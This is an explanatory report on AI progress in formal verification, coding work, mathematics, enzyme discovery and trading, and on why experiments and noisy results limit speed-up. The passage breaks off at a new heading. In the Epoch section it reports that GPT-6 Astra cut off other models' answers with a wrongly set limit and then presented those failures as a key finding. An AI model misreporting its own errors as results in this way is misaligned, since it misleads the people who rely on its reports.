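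People have rarely verified large programs because it takes so long. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with around 10,000 lines of code. Its proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Early language models were little help with such work, and GPT-4 could prove only 20% of a sample of theorems from the project. Later, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself, though it still needed an expert to manage its work.

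In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). For some libraries, it first had to repair faults it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes one result, that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

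The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 team proved that its code does everything its specification requires, while a proof that a program never makes a memory error doesn't show that it gives the right answers. Even so, 123 libraries is a lot in a field where one project could take a team years. Formal verification was a rare specialty even among professional programmers, so this is good evidence that AI can become expert in a demanding field when a machine can check every step.

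Someone still has to decide what to prove. If the specification for the loan program gives the wrong rule for leap years, the program can be proved to meet it and still calculate the wrong payment. Software outside the proof can also fail. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes *fuzzing* a verified version of the compression program zlib, which means feeding it huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to try to make it crash. The fuzzing found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needed to run.

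### Results from real work

In early 2025, METR also tested how AI tools affect the speed of experienced programmers. It recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks from large open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed they had saved 20%.

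METR began a second trial later that year and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Some developers had refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and others had held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

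Both trials used models that are now obsolete, so they are weak evidence of how much programmers gain from AI in December 2026. But the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether the models helped or hindered their work, even after finishing it. Testimonials about newer models may contain the same mistake.

Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used it for more than 20 billion tokens of practical work. Its writers concluded that models of this class are "fully capable AI Engineers". That work was much more varied than any benchmark, but the writers chose the tasks themselves and had no fixed standard for judging the results.

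Epoch AI did set such a standard, using its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Every result would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

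The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The code ran, so an automatic test might have passed it, but a competent researcher would have suspected the set-up.

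Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Only part of this work is software engineering, and Epoch had made the test harder by removing a basic charting task. Fable 5.1 usually did that task acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work.

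### Missing skill and missing knowledge

A model that fails at a real job may lack a skill, or it may lack information that the people around it have. For example, the loan company's programmers may know that one large customer's payments must always round down because of a promise somebody made in 2019, and a newcomer could not work that out through general ability alone.

People need this kind of knowledge too. Kwa and colleagues compared contract programmers with the regular maintainers of some of METR's own code on a handful of tasks, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The contractors were professionals, so most of the difference presumably came from the maintainers' knowledge of the code. METR's time horizons are mostly based on how long tasks took people who were new to the project. A model with a one-week horizon may therefore be able to do work that takes a capable newcomer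 a week but might take a regular maintainer a day or less.

The AI's lack of project knowledge could also help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial. The developers had worked on their projects for years and had a lot of knowledge about them that the AI lacked. They had to explain it to the AI or correct its work afterwards.

Missing information doesn't explain the recent failures as well. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria count only what a model could infer from the material it was given. When an agent repairs one copy of a fault and leaves another, the information it needed was in the code. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while an Epoch designer drew a clean, simple one. Astra also had everything it needed to discover that its own limit had cut off the answers. These are failures of judgment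 that more documents wouldn't have prevented.

Nobody has measured how much of the remaining gap comes from missing knowledge and how much from a lack of skill. A company could find out by giving an agent the same set of jobs twice, first with only the code and then with years of bug reports, design documents and internal messages as well. Any improvement the second time would show how much of the gap was due to missing knowledge. Giving the same jobs and documents to a few experienced programmers from outside the company would show how much of the rest was due to a lack of skill.

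The answer would affect how long an AI needs to become a good software engineer at a particular firm. A model can read a million lines of code far faster than a new employee, and it can save what it learns in files for later sessions. Better judgment may take another round of training, with graders who can recognize good work. That could require a lot of expert time, since maintainers spent 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. Some of the firm's knowledge isn't written down, so the AI would have to ask the people who have it and wait for their replies.

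## Science and new technology, where experiments take time

A plant breeder who wants to know whether a new wheat survives drought has to sow it, withhold water and wait for the harvest. An AI could read every paper on wheat in the meantime and still not have the answer. Programmers rarely wait that long for a result, so how quickly AI systems became good at software is weak evidence of how soon they could become good at plant breeding.

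Experiments take up only part of a scientist's time, though, and the share varies greatly between sciences. The table divides research into six steps, using the wheat as an example, and shows which work faster thinking shortens. Real projects go back and forth between the steps.

| Step | Faster thinking shortens | Faster thinking leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Reading earlier work and finding what nobody has tried | Learning whether the answer turns out to be useful |
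| Forming a hypothesis | Listing explanations, such as deeper roots, and what each predicts | Making observations that nobody has made yet |
| Designing a test | Working out how many plots to sow and how to compare them | Obtaining seed, land and permits |
| Running the test | Scheduling, and noticing early that a plot has failed | Growing the wheat |
| Judging the result | Statistics and comparison with earlier trials | Repeating the trial in another year's weather |
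| Turning the finding into technology | Planning production and drafting applications | Multiplying the seed, official trials and persuading farmers |

### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, because they test their claims by proving them. Proof checkers such as Lean work on theorems as well as on programs. Nearly all the work in mathematics is thinking, and AI has already surpassed the experts in this field.

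In mid-2025, the best models matched the world's strongest high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only about sixteen months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's unreleased Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. As with earlier gains, much of this progress came from developers replacing one model with a better one.

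*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open math problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were settled in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The average from 1992 to 2025 was less than one a year, so the pace has risen at least seventyfold. A problem that papers often mention isn't necessarily deep, but this ranking is less open to cherry-picking than a company's own list of its successes.

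An older count suggests a similar jump. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that half were settled in about 117 years. At that rate, about 1% of open conjectures would be settled every twenty months. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its data.

One of the new results concerns how many colors it takes to color every point of an endless sheet of paper so that no two points exactly one inch apart have the same color. Two are too few, because the three corners of a triangle with one-inch sides must all have different colors. Mathematicians had known since about 1950 that seven are enough, and since 2018 that four are not. An unreleased OpenAI model has now proved that five aren't enough either, so the answer must be six or seven. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists this proof among the hundreds of papers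 that OpenAI released on October 6.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost per result was about eleven times that, still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

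A model that fails on nine problems in ten may be solving only those that happen to suit it. The counts don't support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, because a computer can search through huge numbers of cases. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. The Riemann hypothesis is also hard to dismiss as a lucky choice, since people had named it in advance as a test. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, making this point. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 a week before the announcement.

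Computers have also sped up the checking of results. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the AI's explanation of the Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at twenty pages a day. Nobody has to read it to check the proof, which comes with a Lean certificate, and within two days some experts who had checked the certificate were convinced. Red Sky Alliance's *Solving an Old Math Problem* reports that another result Alpöge announced, on a problem open since 1939, had been verified by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. By contrast, mathematicians in the 2000s took about three years to satisfy themselves that Grigori Perelman had proved the Poincaré conjecture.

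People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, a few days after the release, nobody had done this for OpenAI's results. Only 42% of those results came with a complete certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

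Choosing a question may become the hard part. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, compares good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can invent a problem whose answer would teach nobody anything, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi. Mathematicians often learn that a question was fruitful only when later work builds on it, and they can't use a proof checker to find out sooner.

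The proofs have not produced any technology so far either. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly, but the improvement is far too small for anyone to adopt it soon. But Aaronson expects uses to follow once people, or other AI models, understand the ideas well enough to apply them.

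### A day's search for new enzymes

Some biology can also be done without a laboratory, because researchers can search databases that hold the DNA sequences of a vast number of organisms. In September, Anthropic announced the result of one such search in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company had asked its agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend against viruses.

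The search described in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input after the first instructions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. Starting from 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, the agents picked out about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

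An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The row looks like part of CRISPR, a bacterial defense that stores short guides in a similar row and uses them to aim an enzyme at matching DNA. Biologists have turned CRISPR into the standard tool for editing genes.

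Anthropic's scientists then tested ART in the laboratory and found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, so they probably have a function. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Nobody knows what ART is for, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes.

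It is also unclear how new the finding was. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more likely that human direction and earlier knowledge played a larger part in the search than the company suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

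Mestre's dissertation is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet compare it with the agents' result. If the agents worked unaided, they found in a day something a specialist had found during a doctorate, which presumably included much other work. If experts guided them, the 21.5 hours don't include the experts' share of the work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote the scientific paper are senior molecular biologists.

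### Finding out what an enzyme does

The agents could search so quickly because all the data already existed, but biologists need new data to learn what ART does. A DNA sequence shows which proteins an organism can make, and programs such as AlphaFold can predict their shapes, but what a protein does also depends on what it interacts with inside a living cell and when.

Recent work on DRT3, a bacterial defense with two reverse transcriptases, illustrates the labor involved. Biologists found it in a survey of defense systems and showed that it protects bacteria from viruses, but how it works remained unresolved for several years, according to *Protein-directed nucleotide selection in the DRT3 defense system*. *Coordinated RNA- and protein-templated synthesis of double-stranded DNA* describes one team's attempt to work it out. The researchers wanted to pull the enzymes out of the cell to see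 what was attached to them, so they added a small tag to the end of each protein as a handle. The tags destroyed the defense completely. The team used AlphaFold's predictions to choose other places for the tag and eventually found one that left the system working. Next they disabled each enzyme in turn and learned that the defense needs both. Then they pulled out the tagged enzyme and found the other one bound to it, but only when both were intact.

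An AI could have suggested places for the tag within minutes, and in a sense one did. But the researchers still had to test each suggestion by altering the DNA, growing the bacteria, infecting them and seeing which survived. They also couldn't plan the later experiments in detail until they had a tag that worked.

Anthropic's agents wrote 19 reports in under a day. If a laboratory needed six months to test each one, testing them one at a time would take nearly ten years. Hiring more people would let it run several tests at once, but wouldn't make each test much shorter.

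The history of CRISPR spans an even longer delay, but most of those years were not spent on experiments. Researchers first noticed the odd repeats in 1987, others showed in 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses, and the first CRISPR medicine was approved in 2023. Few people were working on the repeats in the 1990s, and the decisive test in 2007 consisted of exposing yogurt bacteria to viruses and reading the survivors' DNA. Retrons, another family of bacterial reverse transcriptases, were long "molecular curiosities" with no known function, as *Landscape of retron diversity across the SPIRE microbial metagenome resource* recounts, until biologists found that many of them also defend against viruses. An AI that could give every curiosity its full attention would avoid the years of neglect, and might find out what ART does far sooner than these histories suggest.

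AI could also save time in interpreting results. Anthropic gives the example of the biologist Iain Cheeseman, who switches off genes in human cells and studies what changes. Cheeseman can recall the function of about 5,000 genes, but he needed hundreds of hours to interpret the data. A doctoral student, Matteo Di Bernardo, built a system on Claude that follows Cheeseman's approach and flags the genes most worth pursuing. But simpler steps can be harder for AI than expected. In another Anthropic case study, even the strongest agents did not reliably fetch the right virus sequences from a public database. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers gave them a dedicated program for the task.

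An AI can be an expert in biology even if it has to wait for bacteria to grow, as human biologists do. But the delays affect how soon it could learn the unwritten parts of the job, such as which tests tend to fail and why. They also limit how soon its expertise could lead to anything useful.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described these limits using the economic concept of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a bit more of one input while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and over what period. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces the passage.

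He listed five things that can hold back a very intelligent system. Some processes in the outside world take a certain amount of time, and intelligence doesn't make cells or animals grow faster. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have more ideas than accelerators can test. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose limits through laws, habits and reluctance to change. Finally, physical laws make some things impossible.

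Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing experiments in a dish to replace slower ones in animals. He estimated that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. The economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress because he thinks human failings and legal constraints will limit it more than Amodei supposes.

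Clinical trials are an important test of who is right. Amodei argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so that it takes a great many patients to tell the effect from chance. A standard rule of thumb supports him. To detect an effect of size *d*, measured in standard deviations, a trial needs roughly

16/*d*²

patients in each group. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while one four times as strong needs only 25. An AI that designed much better drugs would therefore get clear answers from much smaller trials.

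Doctors must treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. If the harm takes five years to appear, they must also wait that long.

### A project in which only the thinking gets faster

Suppose a company wants to turn a newly found enzyme into a medicine, which would take a human team ten years. The table's breakdown of those years is invented and assumes that no steps overlap.

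| Step | Thinking, months | Waiting, months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 4 | 0 |
| Forming hypotheses | 8 | 0 |
| Designing tests | 10 | 0 |
| Running laboratory and animal tests | 0 | 30 |
| Judging the results | 12 | 0 |
| Trials, approval and manufacturing | 6 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 80 |

If an AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, 40 months shrink to 12 days. The 80 months of waiting remain, so the project takes 6.7 years instead of ten. In general, if thinking takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

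1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* at one third and *s* at 100, this comes to 1.49. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine. Infinitely fast thinking would raise the factor only to 1.5 and save the last 12 days, so the marginal return to intelligence here is low.

An AI can save more time by thinking better than by thinking faster. If it chose its experiments well, it might need half as many rounds of laboratory and animal tests, and if it designed a stronger drug, that drug might get through its trials sooner.

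| Change | Time for the project |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 6.7 years |
| Also half the wait for laboratory and animal tests | 5.5 years |
| Also half the wait for trials, approval and manufacturing | 3.4 years |

To match Amodei's tenfold estimate by finishing in one year, the company would have to cut its 80 months of waiting to less than 12.

About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach patients. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in three, the same number of trials would produce more than three times as many medicines, though none would arrive any earlier. General models can already design proteins that bind to a chosen target, but Adaptyv Bio, which tests such designs, answers "no, not yet" to the question of whether AI can now solve all diseases.

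### Automated laboratories

Robots can remove some of the waiting between experiments. Suppose bacteria need 16 hours to grow. A technician who starts a new round each working morning completes five rounds a week, while a robot that starts each round as soon as the last one ends, including at night and on weekends, completes ten and a half. The robot can also run hundreds of samples in parallel. But when each round depends on the one before, the robot is only about twice as fast, because the bacteria still need 16 hours to grow.

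The best-known trial of such a laboratory was in chemistry. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory spent 17 days mixing and baking powders, with software choosing the recipes and interpreting the results. Its team reported that it had made 41 of the 58 compounds it aimed for. The robots sped up the tests, but when the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray measurements, they concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials, largely because the software had misread the patterns. Models have improved greatly since then, and a current one might not make the same mistakes.

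Much of the AI that companies sell for science in 2026 speeds up the work around experiments. According to R&D World, Claude Science links more than 60 scientific databases and tools, assigns tasks to specialized agents and has another agent check citations and calculations. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said the company did not advise letting Claude write clinical trials and deal with regulators on its own.

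### The case for a technology explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people, because developers use more computing power each year and make better use of it. AI's share is small at first, but at that rate it soon exceeds the human share.

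If human research effort grew by 4% a year, for example, AI research effort would grow by 2,000%, or 21-fold. If AI started out doing 1% as much research as people, it would do about a fifth as much after one year, four times as much after two, and more than eighty times as much after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted in March 2025 that progress would speed up most in fields where reasoning or simulation is enough, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development and particle physics. The events of 2026 fit that prediction well.

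The strongest reply is that new technology needs experiments, trials and factories as well as thought, and that the scarcest of these limits how fast it can be developed. For example, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorized it in December, after eleven months of trials and preparations for manufacturing, even though the emergency had removed many of the usual obstacles. Some of the delay was procedural. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

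An enormous AI workforce could work on thousands of projects at once, so a decade might bring many more inventions even if each took years. This is the best answer to the objection, but it works only for inventions that don't depend on one another. The past century produced transistors, then computers, then the internet, and engineers had to build and use each one to learn what the next required. If one generation of technology takes 6.7 years, as in the example of the medicine, about one and a half generations would fit in a decade. Thousands of parallel projects would also compete for the same laboratories, trial patients and skilled technicians.

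Measurements so far show that discovery has sped up more than the use of discoveries. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that reports of new software security flaws had risen sharply, while the number of flaws exploited by attackers had grown much more slowly. It described acceleration in mathematics as likely but hard to measure, though it was published before the October results. No comparable figures exist for medicines or materials, where any effect of the 2026 models would take years to appear.

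To fit a century of progress into a decade, AI would therefore have to shorten the time spent waiting for experiments about as much as the time spent thinking. Accurate simulations of cells and bodies would reduce that wait the most, but biologists would have to build them from experiments that still run at the old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to cause explosive industrial growth, which would supply more laboratories and factories, but people and machines would have to build the first ones at something like today's pace.

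## Trading, where results are noisy and rivals adapt

Trading requires only a computer and a brokerage account, and it produces new results every second the market is open, whereas a biology experiment may take months. But a fast learner would not necessarily get rich before it could become a good biologist, because each trading result carries very little information. A profit may come from skill, luck or a rise in the whole market, and a method that works may stop working once other traders find it.

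### What a quantitative trader does

A *quantitative trader* buys and sells by rules that a computer can test and carry out. Suppose a trader suspects that shares tend to recover within a week if they fall sharply on a day with no news about the company. Forced selling could cause such falls, for example when a fund needs cash quickly.

The trader first needs years of prices and time-stamped news, including records of companies that later went bankrupt. Leaving those out would make buying shares after a price fall look much safer than it was. The trader uses this data to build a *signal*, a number for each share that estimates how much its price will rise or fall. The trader then decides the size of each position. A strong signal justifies a larger purchase, but not if the price swings wildly or the portfolio already holds ten similar companies. *Execution* is the buying and selling, usually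 in small pieces to keep costs down. Risk control means setting limits in advance, such as how much the fund may lose in a week before it cuts its positions.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, writes in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that a person can spend a whole career on one part of this process. An AI with general skills would have a head start on the programming and statistics. It could check at once whether its code runs, but it couldn't check whether the signal will keep predicting prices.

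### Why an edge is hard to find and keep

An *edge*, or alpha, is the trading profit someone can expect beyond the return of the market as a whole, after subtracting costs and adjusting for risk. Someone who holds an index fund in a good year makes money without having an edge.

Edges are scarce because prices already reflect much of what other traders know. If public reports showed that a $50 share was worth $60, traders would buy it until the price was close to $60. The *efficient-market hypothesis* says that prices fully reflect the available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it.

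In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices can't fully reflect all available information if that information costs money to collect. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would stop reflecting what research finds. In their model, prices stay just inaccurate enough for informed traders to recover what they spend on research.

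AI makes research cheaper, so a system that read every filing by every small company might find pricing errors too small to be worth an analyst's salary. Its owner would profit until rivals had similar systems, and then the remaining errors would shrink to match the lower cost of finding them. Unlike an AI programmer, which can be useful even if better programmers exist, an AI trader has an edge only if its forecasts are better than those already built into the price.

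Trading strategies earn less after they are published. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 company characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. Trading on them earned 26% less after the original data ended but before publication, and 58% less after publication, so a strategy that had returned 10% a year would then have returned 4.2%. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck in the original studies could explain, and attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

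Even a secret edge can support only so much money, because large orders move prices. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), a study of AI traders, estimates this cost with a common rule:

cost = *σ* × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *σ* is the share's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price moves), *Q* is the order size and *V* is the share's normal daily trading volume. Suppose *σ* is 2%, *V* is $100 million, and a trader correctly expects the share to rise 0.3%.

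| Order | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.10% | $500 |
| $1 million | 0.20% | $1,000 |
| $2 million | 0.28% | about $340 |
| $3 million | 0.35% | loss of about $1,400 |

The trader does best with $1 million and worse with more. This limit is called the *capacity* of an edge, and it rules out some of the fortunes people imagine an AI making. An AI that earned 2% every trading day would turn $100,000 into about $15 million in a year, $2 billion in two and more than $300 billion in three. It might manage such returns for a while with a small account, but its own orders would use up the opportunities long before the third year.

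### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Traders compare results by the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what Treasury bills pay) divided by the standard deviation of returns. It is usually stated per year. A fund that beats Treasury bills by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. The US stock market's long-run ratio is around 0.4.

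To judge whether luck could explain a result, statisticians divide the average by its standard error, which here is the variability divided by the square root of the number of years. The answer is the *t-statistic*:

*t* ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy with no edge reaches a *t* of 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance, about once in 44 tries. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good, needs four years to reach it. A Sharpe ratio of 2 over two weeks gives a *t* of only about 0.4, and a strategy with no edge would do at least that well about 35% of the time.

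An AI that can invent strategies quickly makes this problem worse. Suppose it writes 1,000 rules overnight and gives each a *backtest*, a trial on five years of past prices. If all the rules are worthless, their measured Sharpe ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of 1,000 random draws is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the best rule will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.45. Roughly 23 rules will pass the usual threshold. The remedy is a *held-out test*, on prices not used in the search, but each held-out period works only once, because a researcher who keeps testing rules on it until one passes has made it part of the search.

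Traders can find out sooner whether a strategy works if they make many small, independent bets. As in the example of the loan officer, it takes about 10,000 cases to distinguish a pattern that is right 51% of the time from luck. A firm that places 1,000 such bets a day would reach that number in two weeks. High-frequency trading therefore suits a fast learner much better than picking a few shares to hold for a year.

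Trading costs and correlated results make this harder. If each of those bets gains or loses 0.5%, the average gain is 0.01% of the money staked, and Wang charges at least 0.05% for every simulated trade. Only a firm with much lower costs could profit from the pattern. Bets made at the same time are also rarely independent, because shares tend to fall together. If every pair of results has a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand simultaneous bets provide only as much information as 91 independent ones. These numbers make Shanteau's finding that stockbrokers perform badly despite daily feedback less surprising.

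### When the model remembers the past

AlphaZero practiced on 40 million chess games. A century of daily share prices covers only about 25,000 trading days, all from a single history, and recorded prices do not react to the learner's orders as live prices would.

Language models have a further problem with backtests, because their training data may include what happened next. Wang asked one of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, and gave it no data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship. It got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance. A strategy that such a model designs may therefore do well in a 2022 backtest because the model's training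 data showed which shares went up.

Careless record-keeping can also let future information into a test. Wang tried a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When each headline was matched to that day's closing price, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the close, so nobody could have traded on them at that price. When Wang used each headline only after its actual publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

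Testing a model only on prices from after its training ended removes the memory problem but leaves at most a few months of data, which is rarely enough, as the arithmetic above shows.

### Trials at live prices

In live trading, a model can't have already seen the prices it needs to predict, so several groups have given AI models accounts and let them trade. The best known example is Alpha Arena, a contest that the startup Nof1 runs with real money.

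In Alpha Arena's first season, in October and November 2025, six models each got $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts with borrowed money for 17 days. About ten days in, the leading models had more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025) found that a program trading the same assets at random would match the leader about 10% of the time. The market then turned. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Max finished 22% up and DeepSeek v3.1 5% up. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost between 31% and 63%, with GPT-5 last. Nof1, which ran the contest, had warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes might be luck.

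The next round, later that November, had eight models and four contests. For about two weeks, the models traded tokens that follow the prices of US technology shares, starting each contest with a new $10,000. One contest had no special conditions, one required defensive trading, one let the models see their rivals' results, and one allowed high leverage. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of the money, according to a 2026 Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of about 35%, in the contest where it could see its rivals' results. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. If each trade had cost 0.01% of the account, trading costs alone would have used up 13% of Qwen's money.

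Jay Azhang, founder of Nof1, told Bloomberg that the models are good at research and at choosing tools but don't know how much weight to give each of the many influences on a share price. They also tend to mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often.

Other contests have had similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 of them. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. The company Recall reported in its newsletter, *In the Arena*, that 14 model instances trading real money were not ready to work unsupervised, although some seemed able to recognize a coming crash.

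In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong's business school began a trial in trading currencies, precious metals and a share index. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, each started with $100,000 and received the same live prices. After six weeks, results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). The school concluded that models which excel at reasoning don't necessarily trade best. The ranking is weak evidence even for that, because ten traders with no skill, whose accounts typically gained or lost about 8% over six weeks, would on average also finish 25 percentage points apart from best to worst.

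*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest record, describing 3,505 agents that traded their users' own money in 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March. All ran on one open model, Qwen3-235B. A second group traded from June to August, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Neither group showed any skill at predicting the direction of prices, and the second lost money and did worse than ordinary retail traders.

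None of these trials shows what the models of late 2026 can do, because no public live trial appears to include a model released since September. Nof1 had not started its second season by the end of November.

### Newer models on past prices

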